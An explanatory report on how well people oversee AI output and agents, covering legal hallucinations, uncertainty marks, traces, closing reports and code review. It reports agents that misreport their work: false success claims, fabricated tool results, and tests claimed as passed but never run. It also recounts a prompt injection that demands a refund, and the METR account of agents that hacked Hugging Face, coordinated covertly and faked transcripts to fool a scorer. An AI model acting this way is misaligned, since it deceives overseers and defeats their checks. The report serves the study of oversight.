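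Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The United States had 574 cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025, according to Legal Reader. However, *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have started to check more carefully, models may invent fewer cases, or judges may have stopped writing about a problem that no longer surprises them. Social Science Space adds that the known cases are a tiny share of all litigation, and probably still would be if the ones courts never noticed were included.

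### Cheap cues and costly checks

The experiments and the court cases have the same explanation. A reader who cannot check everything judges quality by signs that are easy to see, such as fluent prose, a thorough explanation or a correctly formatted reference. These signs used to be fairly reliable. For example, someone who could give a case's name, volume and page had usually found the case somewhere. A language model can produce all three without a real case. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that legal citations always follow the same format, which a model can easily imitate.

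Length is also misleading because a longer answer makes more claims, so at the same error rate per claim it contains more errors. But Steyvers's participants became more confident when answers were longer.

Checking, by contrast, has hardly become cheaper. Suppose an employee at the refund desk costs the retailer $30 an hour and needs two minutes to check a claim. Each check then costs $1. If 2% of claims are false, the employee finds an average of one error in every 50 checks, so each error found costs $50. Checking all 40 claims in a reply about a $180 refund would take 80 minutes and cost $40, even though the model wrote the draft in seconds. Skimming the reply is cheaper for the retailer unless a missed error costs it more than $50 on average, but it may cost the customer more.

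The same mismatch appears in court. When a lawyer saves hours by not checking that cited cases exist, the judge and the other side spend their own time looking for them. Fines shift some of this burden back to the lawyer. The Louisiana fine was $1,000 and came with a three-hour course on AI-assisted legal practice.

Research on automation bias fits this account. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that confident language worsens automation bias, but found no study of clinical reasoning that tested this directly.

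Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. The study found that AI drafts often create more editing work than they save, because they run too long, skip follow-up questions and include irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. It compared the drafts with what doctors would have written, so it may underrate some good replies that were simply different. But if the drafts don't save reviewers time on writing, reviewers have little time to spare for checking.

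### Marking uncertain passages

If checking everything takes too much work, software could show reviewers where to look, most directly by marking the passages that the model is unsure about. How well this works depends on how accurate the marks are, as *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows. In its experiment, people decided whether to accept an AI system's contributions to a joint task. For one group, the researchers added hedges to exactly the contributions that were wrong. For another, the system placed the hedges itself, using a measure of its own uncertainty, and 69% of them fell on wrong contributions.

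| | Accepted without hedges | Accepted with hedges |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers' hedges: wrong, all hedged** | 59% | 34% |
| **Researchers' hedges: correct, none hedged** | 79% | 74% |
| **System's hedges: wrong and hedged** | 57% | 41% |
| **System's hedges: wrong but not hedged** | 56% | 62% |
| **System's hedges: correct but hedged** | 87% | 49% |

Perfect hedges helped people reject errors and did little harm to correct contributions. The system's own hedges helped less with errors, and people rejected many correct contributions that carried one. They also accepted slightly more of the errors without a hedge, as if its absence were a sign of safety. The results for the system's hedges weren't statistically significant, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with similar results, in which highlighting the uncertain parts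 of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

Hallucinations are usually much rarer than the errors in that experiment, which makes accurate marking harder. Suppose 100 refund replies contain 4,000 claims, of which 80 are false, and a tool marks 70% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. It marks 56 false claims and 196 true ones, so nearly four in five marks are false alarms. An employee who checks only the marked claims has 252 to check instead of 4,000, but misses the other 24 false claims, which now look safe because the tool didn't mark them.

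Marks only help reviewers who then check the marked passages, and readers may instead lose interest in the whole text. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting reduced trust even when it marked high-certainty passages in green as well as low-certainty passages in orange. People who saw the highlighting spent less time on the results and clicked on them less.

Some tools express the uncertainty in words instead. Steyvers and colleagues tested explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". To simulate a model that chooses the phrase to match its internal confidence, they kept only the responses where the two happened to match. People's estimates were then better calibrated, and people were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not become more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people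 what the right one is.

A percentage can be harder to interpret than a phrase. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who understood "85% confident" in several ways, including as the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, and how closely it followed its source. One user took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, so this user would not check it again. Programmers have had better results with marks that point to an action. Warren and colleagues cite another study in which programmers finished faster when the code they would probably need to edit was highlighted.

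### Sources, checklists and samples

Linking each claim to a source makes checking easier, if someone opens the link. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and others in which people who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the answer, though they still accepted some wrong ones. Another study they cite found that people engaged more with evidence that opened inside the answer, such as in a drop-down panel. For the refund reply, this would mean showing the sentence from section 3 of the policy beside the promise of a full refund, so the employee can compare the two.

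A claim can be wrong even when it links to a source. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which reports that legal research tools that retrieve real documents before writing still hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time. The library also describes a new court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities exist and "are accurately cited".

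Links cannot show what a text leaves out. Fox and colleagues tested a checklist for omissions with AI judges, models that compare a medical note with the transcript of the consultation. The judges did little better than chance when asked whether anything was missing. Fox and colleagues then had software list the facts in the transcript and check whether each one appeared in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. Another flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

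Most omissions still went undetected, and the experiment did not test clinicians using the flags. But the first version names the missing fact, so a clinician can check the flag by looking for that fact alone.

Checking fewer claims saves a proportional amount of time but also finds proportionally fewer errors. If one of 40 claims is false, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it. If four of the 40 are false because they rely on an invented policy clause, the chance of finding at least one is about 43%.

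Samples are much better for measuring an error rate than for catching every error. At $1 per check, the retailer could check five claims from each of 100 replies for $500 and learn whether the rate is closer to 2% or 10%. It could then decide whether to change the model or check every reply. A lawyer filing a brief with 20 citations should look up all 20, because a single invented case can be enough for a fine.

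## Which parts of an agent's run can be inspected?

When the retailer's agent handles the missing coat, a reviewer can inspect the agent's permissions and instructions, its plan, each action it proposes, the trace, its closing report, and the resulting state of the retailer's files and accounts. The trace records the run, including the agent's stated reasoning, its tool calls, their results and any messages.

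Suppose the agent opens the file of another customer with the same surname, copies the bank account number and pays that customer the $180. A reviewer would see a different part of this mistake in each object.

| Object of review | What the reviewer would see | What the reviewer could not tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Permissions and instructions** | The agent may pay refunds of up to $200 and edit customer files | Whether it will pay the right person |
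| **Plan** | "Refund $180 to the customer's account" | Which account number the agent will use |
| **Proposed action** | A payment of $180 to account 30718842 | Whose account that is |
| **Trace** | The agent took the number from another customer's file | What led it to open that file |
| **Closing report** | "I have refunded the customer in full" | That the money went to a stranger |
| **Resulting state** | $180 has gone to an account that is not in the customer's file | Which step went wrong |

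Much of the research on reviewing agents comes from software development, where agents are already common. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers and found four forms of oversight: control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and all used agents at least weekly. The interviews therefore show how frequent users at well-equipped firms work, but can't establish how common each practice is elsewhere.

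### Permissions, instructions and plans

Permissions determine which changes an agent can make and whose approval it needs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats this authority as separate from ability, since a weak model can hold broader credentials than a strong one. If the retailer's payment software rejects refunds above $200, it will block a mistaken payment of $1,800 whatever the model writes. An instruction to pay only the customer's own account gives less protection, because the model may misread or ignore it.

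To control the agent in advance, some of the developers listed files it must never delete or maintained standing instructions for each project. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did, and one used an agent that another team had set up.

In joint planning, developers drafted a plan with the agent, questioned its choices and split large jobs into parts they could test separately. They found it easier to change a design than finished code. But they struggled to judge how much detail to give. An agent fills any gaps in a vague plan itself, while a very detailed plan can take so long to write that the agent no longer saves time. At the refund desk, an employee could put the account number in the plan, but would first have to look it up, which is part of the agent's job.

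The agent may also depart from a plan after someone has approved it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. They compared the agents' plans and closing reports with the log of tool calls, which the surrounding software records without the agent's involvement. They sorted the contents of all three into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and measured how far each agent diverged from its plan:

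Divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

Here *P* is the sequence of planned steps, |*P*| is the number of steps in it and *L* is the sequence of logged actions. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both *P* and *L* in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the refund agent planned five steps, skipped the courier check and did the other four in order, its divergence would be 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

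In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, the mean divergence was 0.36, and agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code. This is plausible because departing from a plan can be the right decision. For example, an agent that learns that the courier has found the coat should drop the payment. The measure also misses mistakes within a step. If the plan included a payment, paying a stranger by mistake would not raise the divergence.

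### Tool calls and their results

A tool call names an operation, such as a payment, and supplies the values it needs. Zhu and Cai regard these structured calls as the most legible way for an agent to act, because the receiving software can check who is calling, reject malformed requests and log the rest. Payment software could reject an account number with a missing digit, but it would accept a valid number that belongs to the wrong person. A reviewer who sees the number in an approval prompt would have to compare it with the customer's file to catch that mistake.

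*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) defines tool hallucination to include the invented tools and arguments mentioned earlier.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models questions that only one particular tool could answer, and then withheld that tool. With no tools available, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, hallucinated a tool in 34.8% of cases. Training it to reason before using tools raised the rate to 90.2%, compared with 41.4% after the same training without the reasoning step. In the newer and larger Qwen3-32B, switching on reasoning raised the rate from 5.1% to 8.8%. Reasoning increased hallucination in both models, but by such different amounts that these figures can't be applied to the leading models of 2026.

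A call to a nonexistent payment tool would normally fail, so somebody is likely to notice. An invented value passed to a real tool is more dangerous because the call can succeed. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a case in which an employee asked a factory agent about defects at a bonding station. The agent made up the station's identifier, found no records under it in the database, and reported that quality at the station was excellent. Across 72 tool calls with no restrictions on such values, the model made up 43% of the identifiers. At the refund desk, a payment tool that accepted only the account linked to the order would prevent refunds to an invented account.

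Agents can also misreport what a tool returned. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) used 1,024 questions that a model could answer only with a tool, and made every tool return something unusable. For example, a request for an account balance might return "#Zx!!". A reply counted as dishonest if it presented a value, such as a balance of $4,182.30, without warning, or refused for a made-up reason, such as a lack of access.

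In the main test, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and 688 of the questions, 14.1% of replies were dishonest. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% when the tool reported success and returned a redacted value. When Sethi and colleagues required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked, the overall rate fell to 0.9%.

The refund agent could make the same mistake if the courier's system reported that the request had succeeded but left the delivery status blank. The agent might then email the customer that the courier had confirmed the loss. A reviewer could not detect the mistake from the email, but could find the blank status in the trace.

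### The trace

A trace lets the reviewer compare each tool result with what the agent did next. But after an early error, the later steps can all be consistent with each other. If the refund agent has the wrong account number, the payment, the note in the file and the confirmation will all match. *FALAT* (2026), which presents a method for tracing failures, notes that each step after an early mistake may look reasonable. Later steps may also show stronger signs of failure than the step that caused the failure, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

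In a customer support example from *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a customer's message contains an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, makes the payment and sends a polite confirmation. The payment did the damage, but the agent had decided to make it in the previous step. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs, the best accuracy at identifying the decisive step was about 14%. *FALAT* reports 29.1% for its own method on a harder set of runs from the benchmark. Both figures are for automated methods, and they show how hard it is to find the source of an error even for a reader who knows that the run failed.

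When several agents share a job, each can act sensibly on incomplete information. Mitchell and colleagues describe failures in which one agent doesn't pass on necessary information or another doesn't ask for it. Suppose one of the retailer's agents reads the courier's note that a neighbour has the coat, but tells the payment agent only that the customer did not receive it. The payment agent's trace would contain no mistake. To find the error, a reviewer would have to compare the courier's note with the message the first agent sent.

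The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored agents live. When they did, they skimmed the trace or relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Some found it hard to correct an agent once it had gone wrong, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, which left little to monitor. Live monitoring may be more worthwhile when an agent works for hours and can do a lot of damage before it finishes.

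### Stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The refund agent might write that the courier's record stops at "out for delivery", so the customer should get her money back. The reviewer can check this reason, but it may not be why the agent paid. The customer may also have threatened to post a bad review, and the agent might have paid her because of the threat even if the record had shown a delivery.

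Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which a model's stated reasoning did not reflect what drove its actions. AI developers generally treat stated reasoning as useful for monitoring, but don't guarantee that it is complete or accurate.

*Causal Agent Replay* proposes a more direct test, which is to change one step and see whether the outcome changes. The retailer could remove the threat from the customer's message and run the agent again. If the agent then didn't refund her, the threat probably mattered, even if it didn't appear in the original reasoning. The retailer would need to repeat the test several times, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

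An agent's stated reasoning can be good evidence of a problem, but reasoning that shows no problem is much weaker evidence that there is none. For example, if an agent writes that it found no delivery record and then tells the customer that the parcel is lost, the reviewer has good evidence that it made up the explanation.

Reviewers also can't always see an agent's full reasoning. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained separate reasoning text. That text's median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the software had recorded summaries.

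### Reading 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outsiders reconstructed what the agents had done. Two worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, and they spent six days at OpenAI.

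OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board they improvised in the cache of a system for installing software packages. They used only the access needed to install packages, so a reviewer who had checked their permissions beforehand could easily have missed this possibility.

The investigators received 1.2 million entries from the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Even at that length, reading all the transcripts would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

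The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and checked samples of the results. The work used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were also hard to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

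The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that some of the AI readers had lied, since copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. It still believed it could not have completed the investigation in the available time without the AI readers.

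The transcripts were not fully reliable either. Some agents had discovered how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and METR found such falsified calls in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all small, easily spotted tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". METR could not rule out having missed more skilful falsifications.

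The raw reasoning helped expose this because agents wrote openly in it about faking their transcripts to fool the test's automated scorer. METR suggests they may not have expected the scorer to read the reasoning, so other agents might be less open.

To check for missing data, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The retailer could similarly match payments in its bank records to the refund agent's traces. A payment with no matching tool call would mean the trace was incomplete or false.

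### The closing report

Most users see far less than METR did, often only the agent's message describing its work. In the coding sessions, agents took a median of 59 actions, while their closing reports made a median of four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. However, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, so an accurate claim like "I updated all twelve files" would count as reporting only one update. The one-in-eleven figure shows how condensed the reports are, but not that they omit anything important.

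The researchers also tested whether reports resembled the plan more than the actual work. With *R* as the sequence of actions in the report, they calculated

Repair = [LCS(*R*, *P*) − LCS(*R*, *L*)] / |*R*|

Suppose the refund agent planned to check the courier's record and then pay, but skipped the check. If it reported doing both, the report would match two steps in the plan and one in the log, so the result would be (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

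The median across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). This pattern remained after the researchers accounted for the lengths of the plan, log and report. They do not interpret it as an intention to mislead, since a model may use its plan as an outline for its summary.

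Some claims had no support in the log. In one report, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. The researchers drew no conclusion about how common such claims were, because the language model they used to compare reports with logs was more lenient than a human reader. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67% and the human only 36%.

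Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied agents that faced an obstacle they could not overcome. They borrowed the term "upward deception" from research on employees who hide failures from their superiors, and defined it as

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*)

where *g* is the user's goal, *τ* is the full run and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent therefore meets the definition if its report indicates success when the run failed, whether or not it intended to deceive anyone. Guo and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks with five kinds of obstacle.

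| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | Answered without mentioning this | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| The agent had no download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72.1% |
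| | Created a fake file | 22.3% |
| The file did not exist online | Did not report that it was missing | 60.7% |
| | Created a fake file | 45.0% |

The models differed widely. GPT-5 always reported missing files, but when it had no tool for a download, it failed to report this 72.5% of the time. In further tests on three of the models, instructions not to guess and to report problems reduced the concealment rate from 64–83% to 25–50%.

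These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because every task was blocked by an obstacle and many prompts required an answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice. Removing that requirement lowered the rates considerably. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But tools break and files go missing often enough that a reviewer shouldn't treat the refund agent's report as proof of payment. The agent might report that the customer had received her money even if the payment tool failed.

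### Files, accounts and messages

The reviewer can check that claim against the bank record. Zhu and Cai call an agent's work verifiable when people can check its success, its compliance with the rules and its important side effects using evidence other than the model's own account. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, compares the state of the system before and after the run. For the refund, a reviewer would compare the payment, the customer's file and the outbox before and after, and check every difference against the employee's request.

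The developers discussed reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of oversight. Many used software that highlights changed lines of code, and they also ran tests. Reviewing an agent's code was harder than reviewing their own because they did not know it well. If they asked the agent to fix a problem, they had to review everything again because the agent might also have changed other parts.

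A reviewer also can't tell from the final state whether the agent reached it in an acceptable way. An agent that refunds the right customer without checking the courier's record leaves the same $180 payment in the accounts as one that checked. The reviewer would need the trace to notice the missing check, and skipping that check on the next claim could lead to a wrong payment.

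## Do reviewers find the errors in an agent's work?

An agent's errors are easy to find when a program crashes or a payment fails. A silent defect is an error that leaves the work looking complete and passing the visible checks. For example, when the refund agent pays a stranger who shares the customer's surname, the payment goes through without an error message. In recent experiments, people missed about half or more of these errors, and were often confident that nothing was wrong.

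### Silent defects in code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a silent defect in two. In the other two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants had to pass these checks before handing in their code, but were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

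In one task, the agent wrote code to add up members' charges. The code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants repaired the silent defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results, or 39%. The rate varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people repaired the billing defect, but only one of 12 repaired a timetable defect that merged back-to-back classes into one. The experiment used only six different silent defects, so another selection could have produced a much higher or lower overall rate.

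Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to repair (79%). Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded.

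They also averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Repairing the defect probably took up part of the difference, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped those who missed one.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each attempt failed.

| What the participant did | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
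| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |

Most people checked the code, but many never tested a particular requirement. Some asked the agent to check its own code or to handle unusual cases. One of the more successful participants noticed that the supplied example did not mix upper-case and lower-case letters, tried a mixed-case input, and saw the code fail. A reminder to "check carefully" would do little for someone who has already rerun the example twice. A list of untested requirements would probably help more.

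Participants completed two rounds of three tasks and saw the results of their solutions from the first round before starting the second. They repaired 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They made additional checks about as often in both rounds, but recognised defects more often in the second. Some had begun to suspect a trap, which an employee reviewing ordinary work has less reason to do.

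A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 (9%) when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But the 11 attempts came from just six people, and two more repairs would have tripled the rate. Participants also found about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one, so the failure did not make them better reviewers overall. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

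The tasks were short and the stakes were low, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because of this. In real projects, people have more reason to check, but they also have far more code to understand.

### Finding errors in a trace

A reviewer can run code an agent writes, but an agent that gathers information leaves only an answer and a record of the pages it visited. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such work, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

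In the initial study, participants used the agent's standard trace, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer.

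The researchers then prepared three kinds of summary by hand and asked people whether an agent's finished answer was correct. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

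Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing whether the agent carried out each one properly. For example, finding the youth price and multiplying it by four visits is a good method even if the agent made up the price.

In the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist and assumptions to the full trace and compared this interface with the standard one. Twelve new participants judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. The counts below are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

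| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers recognised** | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| **Correct answers rejected** | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| **Average time to recognise a wrong answer** | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| **Average confidence after missing an error (1–7)** | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but they did not find more of them. They were also more confident when they missed one. The interface may have contributed to this confidence, because it gave a green tick to any requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong.

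The study was too small to establish either effect firmly. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which few people would do every time at work, and this may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the interfaces.

Interactive traces look more promising for understanding a run. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) built VibeTrace, which turns a coding agent's log into a branching diagram. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about real runs, half with VibeTrace and half with an ordinary log. With VibeTrace they got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log.

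Each question told participants what to look for, however, so the experiment did not test whether they would notice an error unprompted. VibeTrace marks failed steps in red. One user followed these marks and found that the agent had failed to produce a web page because it had no permission to write files. A payment to the wrong account would not be marked in red, because the step would run without a software error. VibeTrace could still help once someone notices the mistake, since the user can return to an earlier step, correct the agent there and keep the work that came before.

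Careful readers can disagree about what a trace shows. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two annotators judged whether the agent had genuinely verified its answer in each of 40 randomly chosen runs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

A person may contribute more by checking something other than the trace. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with several AI agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. The agents also corrected each other and could catch an error first, so these figures are not ordinary detection rates. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

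### Four shortcuts and when they fail

Developers rarely have time to read everything an agent produces. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they interviewed used four shortcuts to review finished work. The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The interviews don't show how many errors each shortcut misses, but the experiments and other studies suggest when each one will fail.

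Many developers treat the plan as a reliable record of what the agent did. One looked at the plan and the final result and did not care what happened in between. This saves a lot of reading if the agent follows the plan and carries out each step correctly. It fails when the agent makes a mistake within a step, such as paying the wrong account, or departs from the plan, as agents often did in the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed.

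Developers also accept passed tests as proof that the code is correct. One interviewee would stop reading the code if people reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them. Relying on passed tests fails when the tests leave out a requirement, as the automatic checks did for every silent defect in Dissanayake's experiment. It also fails when an agent builds the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests. A failed test is more useful evidence than a passed one, because the developer learns from it that something needs attention and roughly where.

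Developers also save time by skimming. They look through the changes for an unnecessary function or a missing file, or compare the agent's explanation with its edits. Skimming can catch large or out-of-place errors. The timetable defect that only one person in 12 repaired was easy to skim over, because the code had a "less than or equal to" sign where it needed "less than".

Some developers trust the agent when they are working with something unfamiliar. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line of the code and deciding that it "looked legit". This is dangerous because people rely on the agent most when they are least able to spot its mistakes. In Dissanayake's experiment, beginners repaired 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but the less experienced participants were not correspondingly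 less confident. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Another interviewee gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when their results agreed. Comparing the results can expose a random error by one agent, but not an error they share, such as the same misreading of an ambiguous instruction.

A shortcut matters more when an error would do more harm. One developer let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Another read and approved every line of code for a larger system, because colleagues made decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how it worked.

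### More code to review

Reviewers find it harder to avoid shortcuts as agents produce more work. Software teams usually submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague can review before the team merges them into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer.

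When the company reached the target in the tenth month, it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI in its records. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before, and the additional ones were larger. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

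A reviewer who has an hour a day to check six changes can spend ten minutes on each. With twelve changes, that falls to five minutes. The reviewer can work longer, hand some of the checking to software or look less closely.

The shares of changes that the company later reversed or fixed stayed flat, which suggests that quality did not collapse. Automated review may have caught errors that people no longer caught. But developers reverse or fix a change only after they notice a problem, so these figures may miss defects that nobody noticed. Because the number of changes doubled, a flat rate also means about twice as many reversals and fixes. He and colleagues studied a single company that embraced AI and let its developers use it without limits, and they treat its results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

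*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular public repositories, though someone may have read some of them without leaving a comment. On the pull requests that did have a recorded review, agents wrote 72% of the review comments.

Projects also seem to decide what to review based on risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 25% of agents' bug fixes and 69% of their changes to tests went unreviewed. The rates for human changes were between 8% and 14%. Leaving tests unreviewed is risky even though customers never use them, because a developer who accepts passed tests as proof depends on those tests being right. The share of agent-written changes that went unreviewed fell over the study period, which began around May 2025.

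When people do review AI-generated code, they tend to discuss it more than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones on average, but those from four of the five agents also drew more comments. This may be because developers often give agents small, well-defined jobs, which can go through quickly, while more complex changes need longer discussion.

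### Does overseeing agents erode skill?

Reviewers need to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake, however much time they have. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that operators of automated systems lose skill through lack of practice. She concluded that they need more training because they still have to handle the rare cases that the machine cannot.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer who delegates coding has fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives or work out why something failed, and review requires the same abilities. A newcomer who starts with agents may never develop them. As agents improve, people also have to step in less often, so they are less prepared when a serious failure occurs.

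The argument assumes that skill helps people find errors and that using agents reduces skill. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues supports the first assumption, since better programmers repaired more silent defects. The evidence for the second is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite users' own accounts of losing their abilities, studies of deskilling, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with language models. Essay writing is a different task from review, and a change in brain connectivity doesn't show how many errors someone would miss. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said "my coding skills are getting rusty", which is plausible but doesn't measure how much skill they lost.

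Their experiment also found no relationship between experience with agents and success at repairing silent defects. If the skill-loss argument is right, frequent users might be expected to do worse, but with 36 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. A more direct test would measure how many errors the same reviewers find before and after a year of delegating the work to agents.

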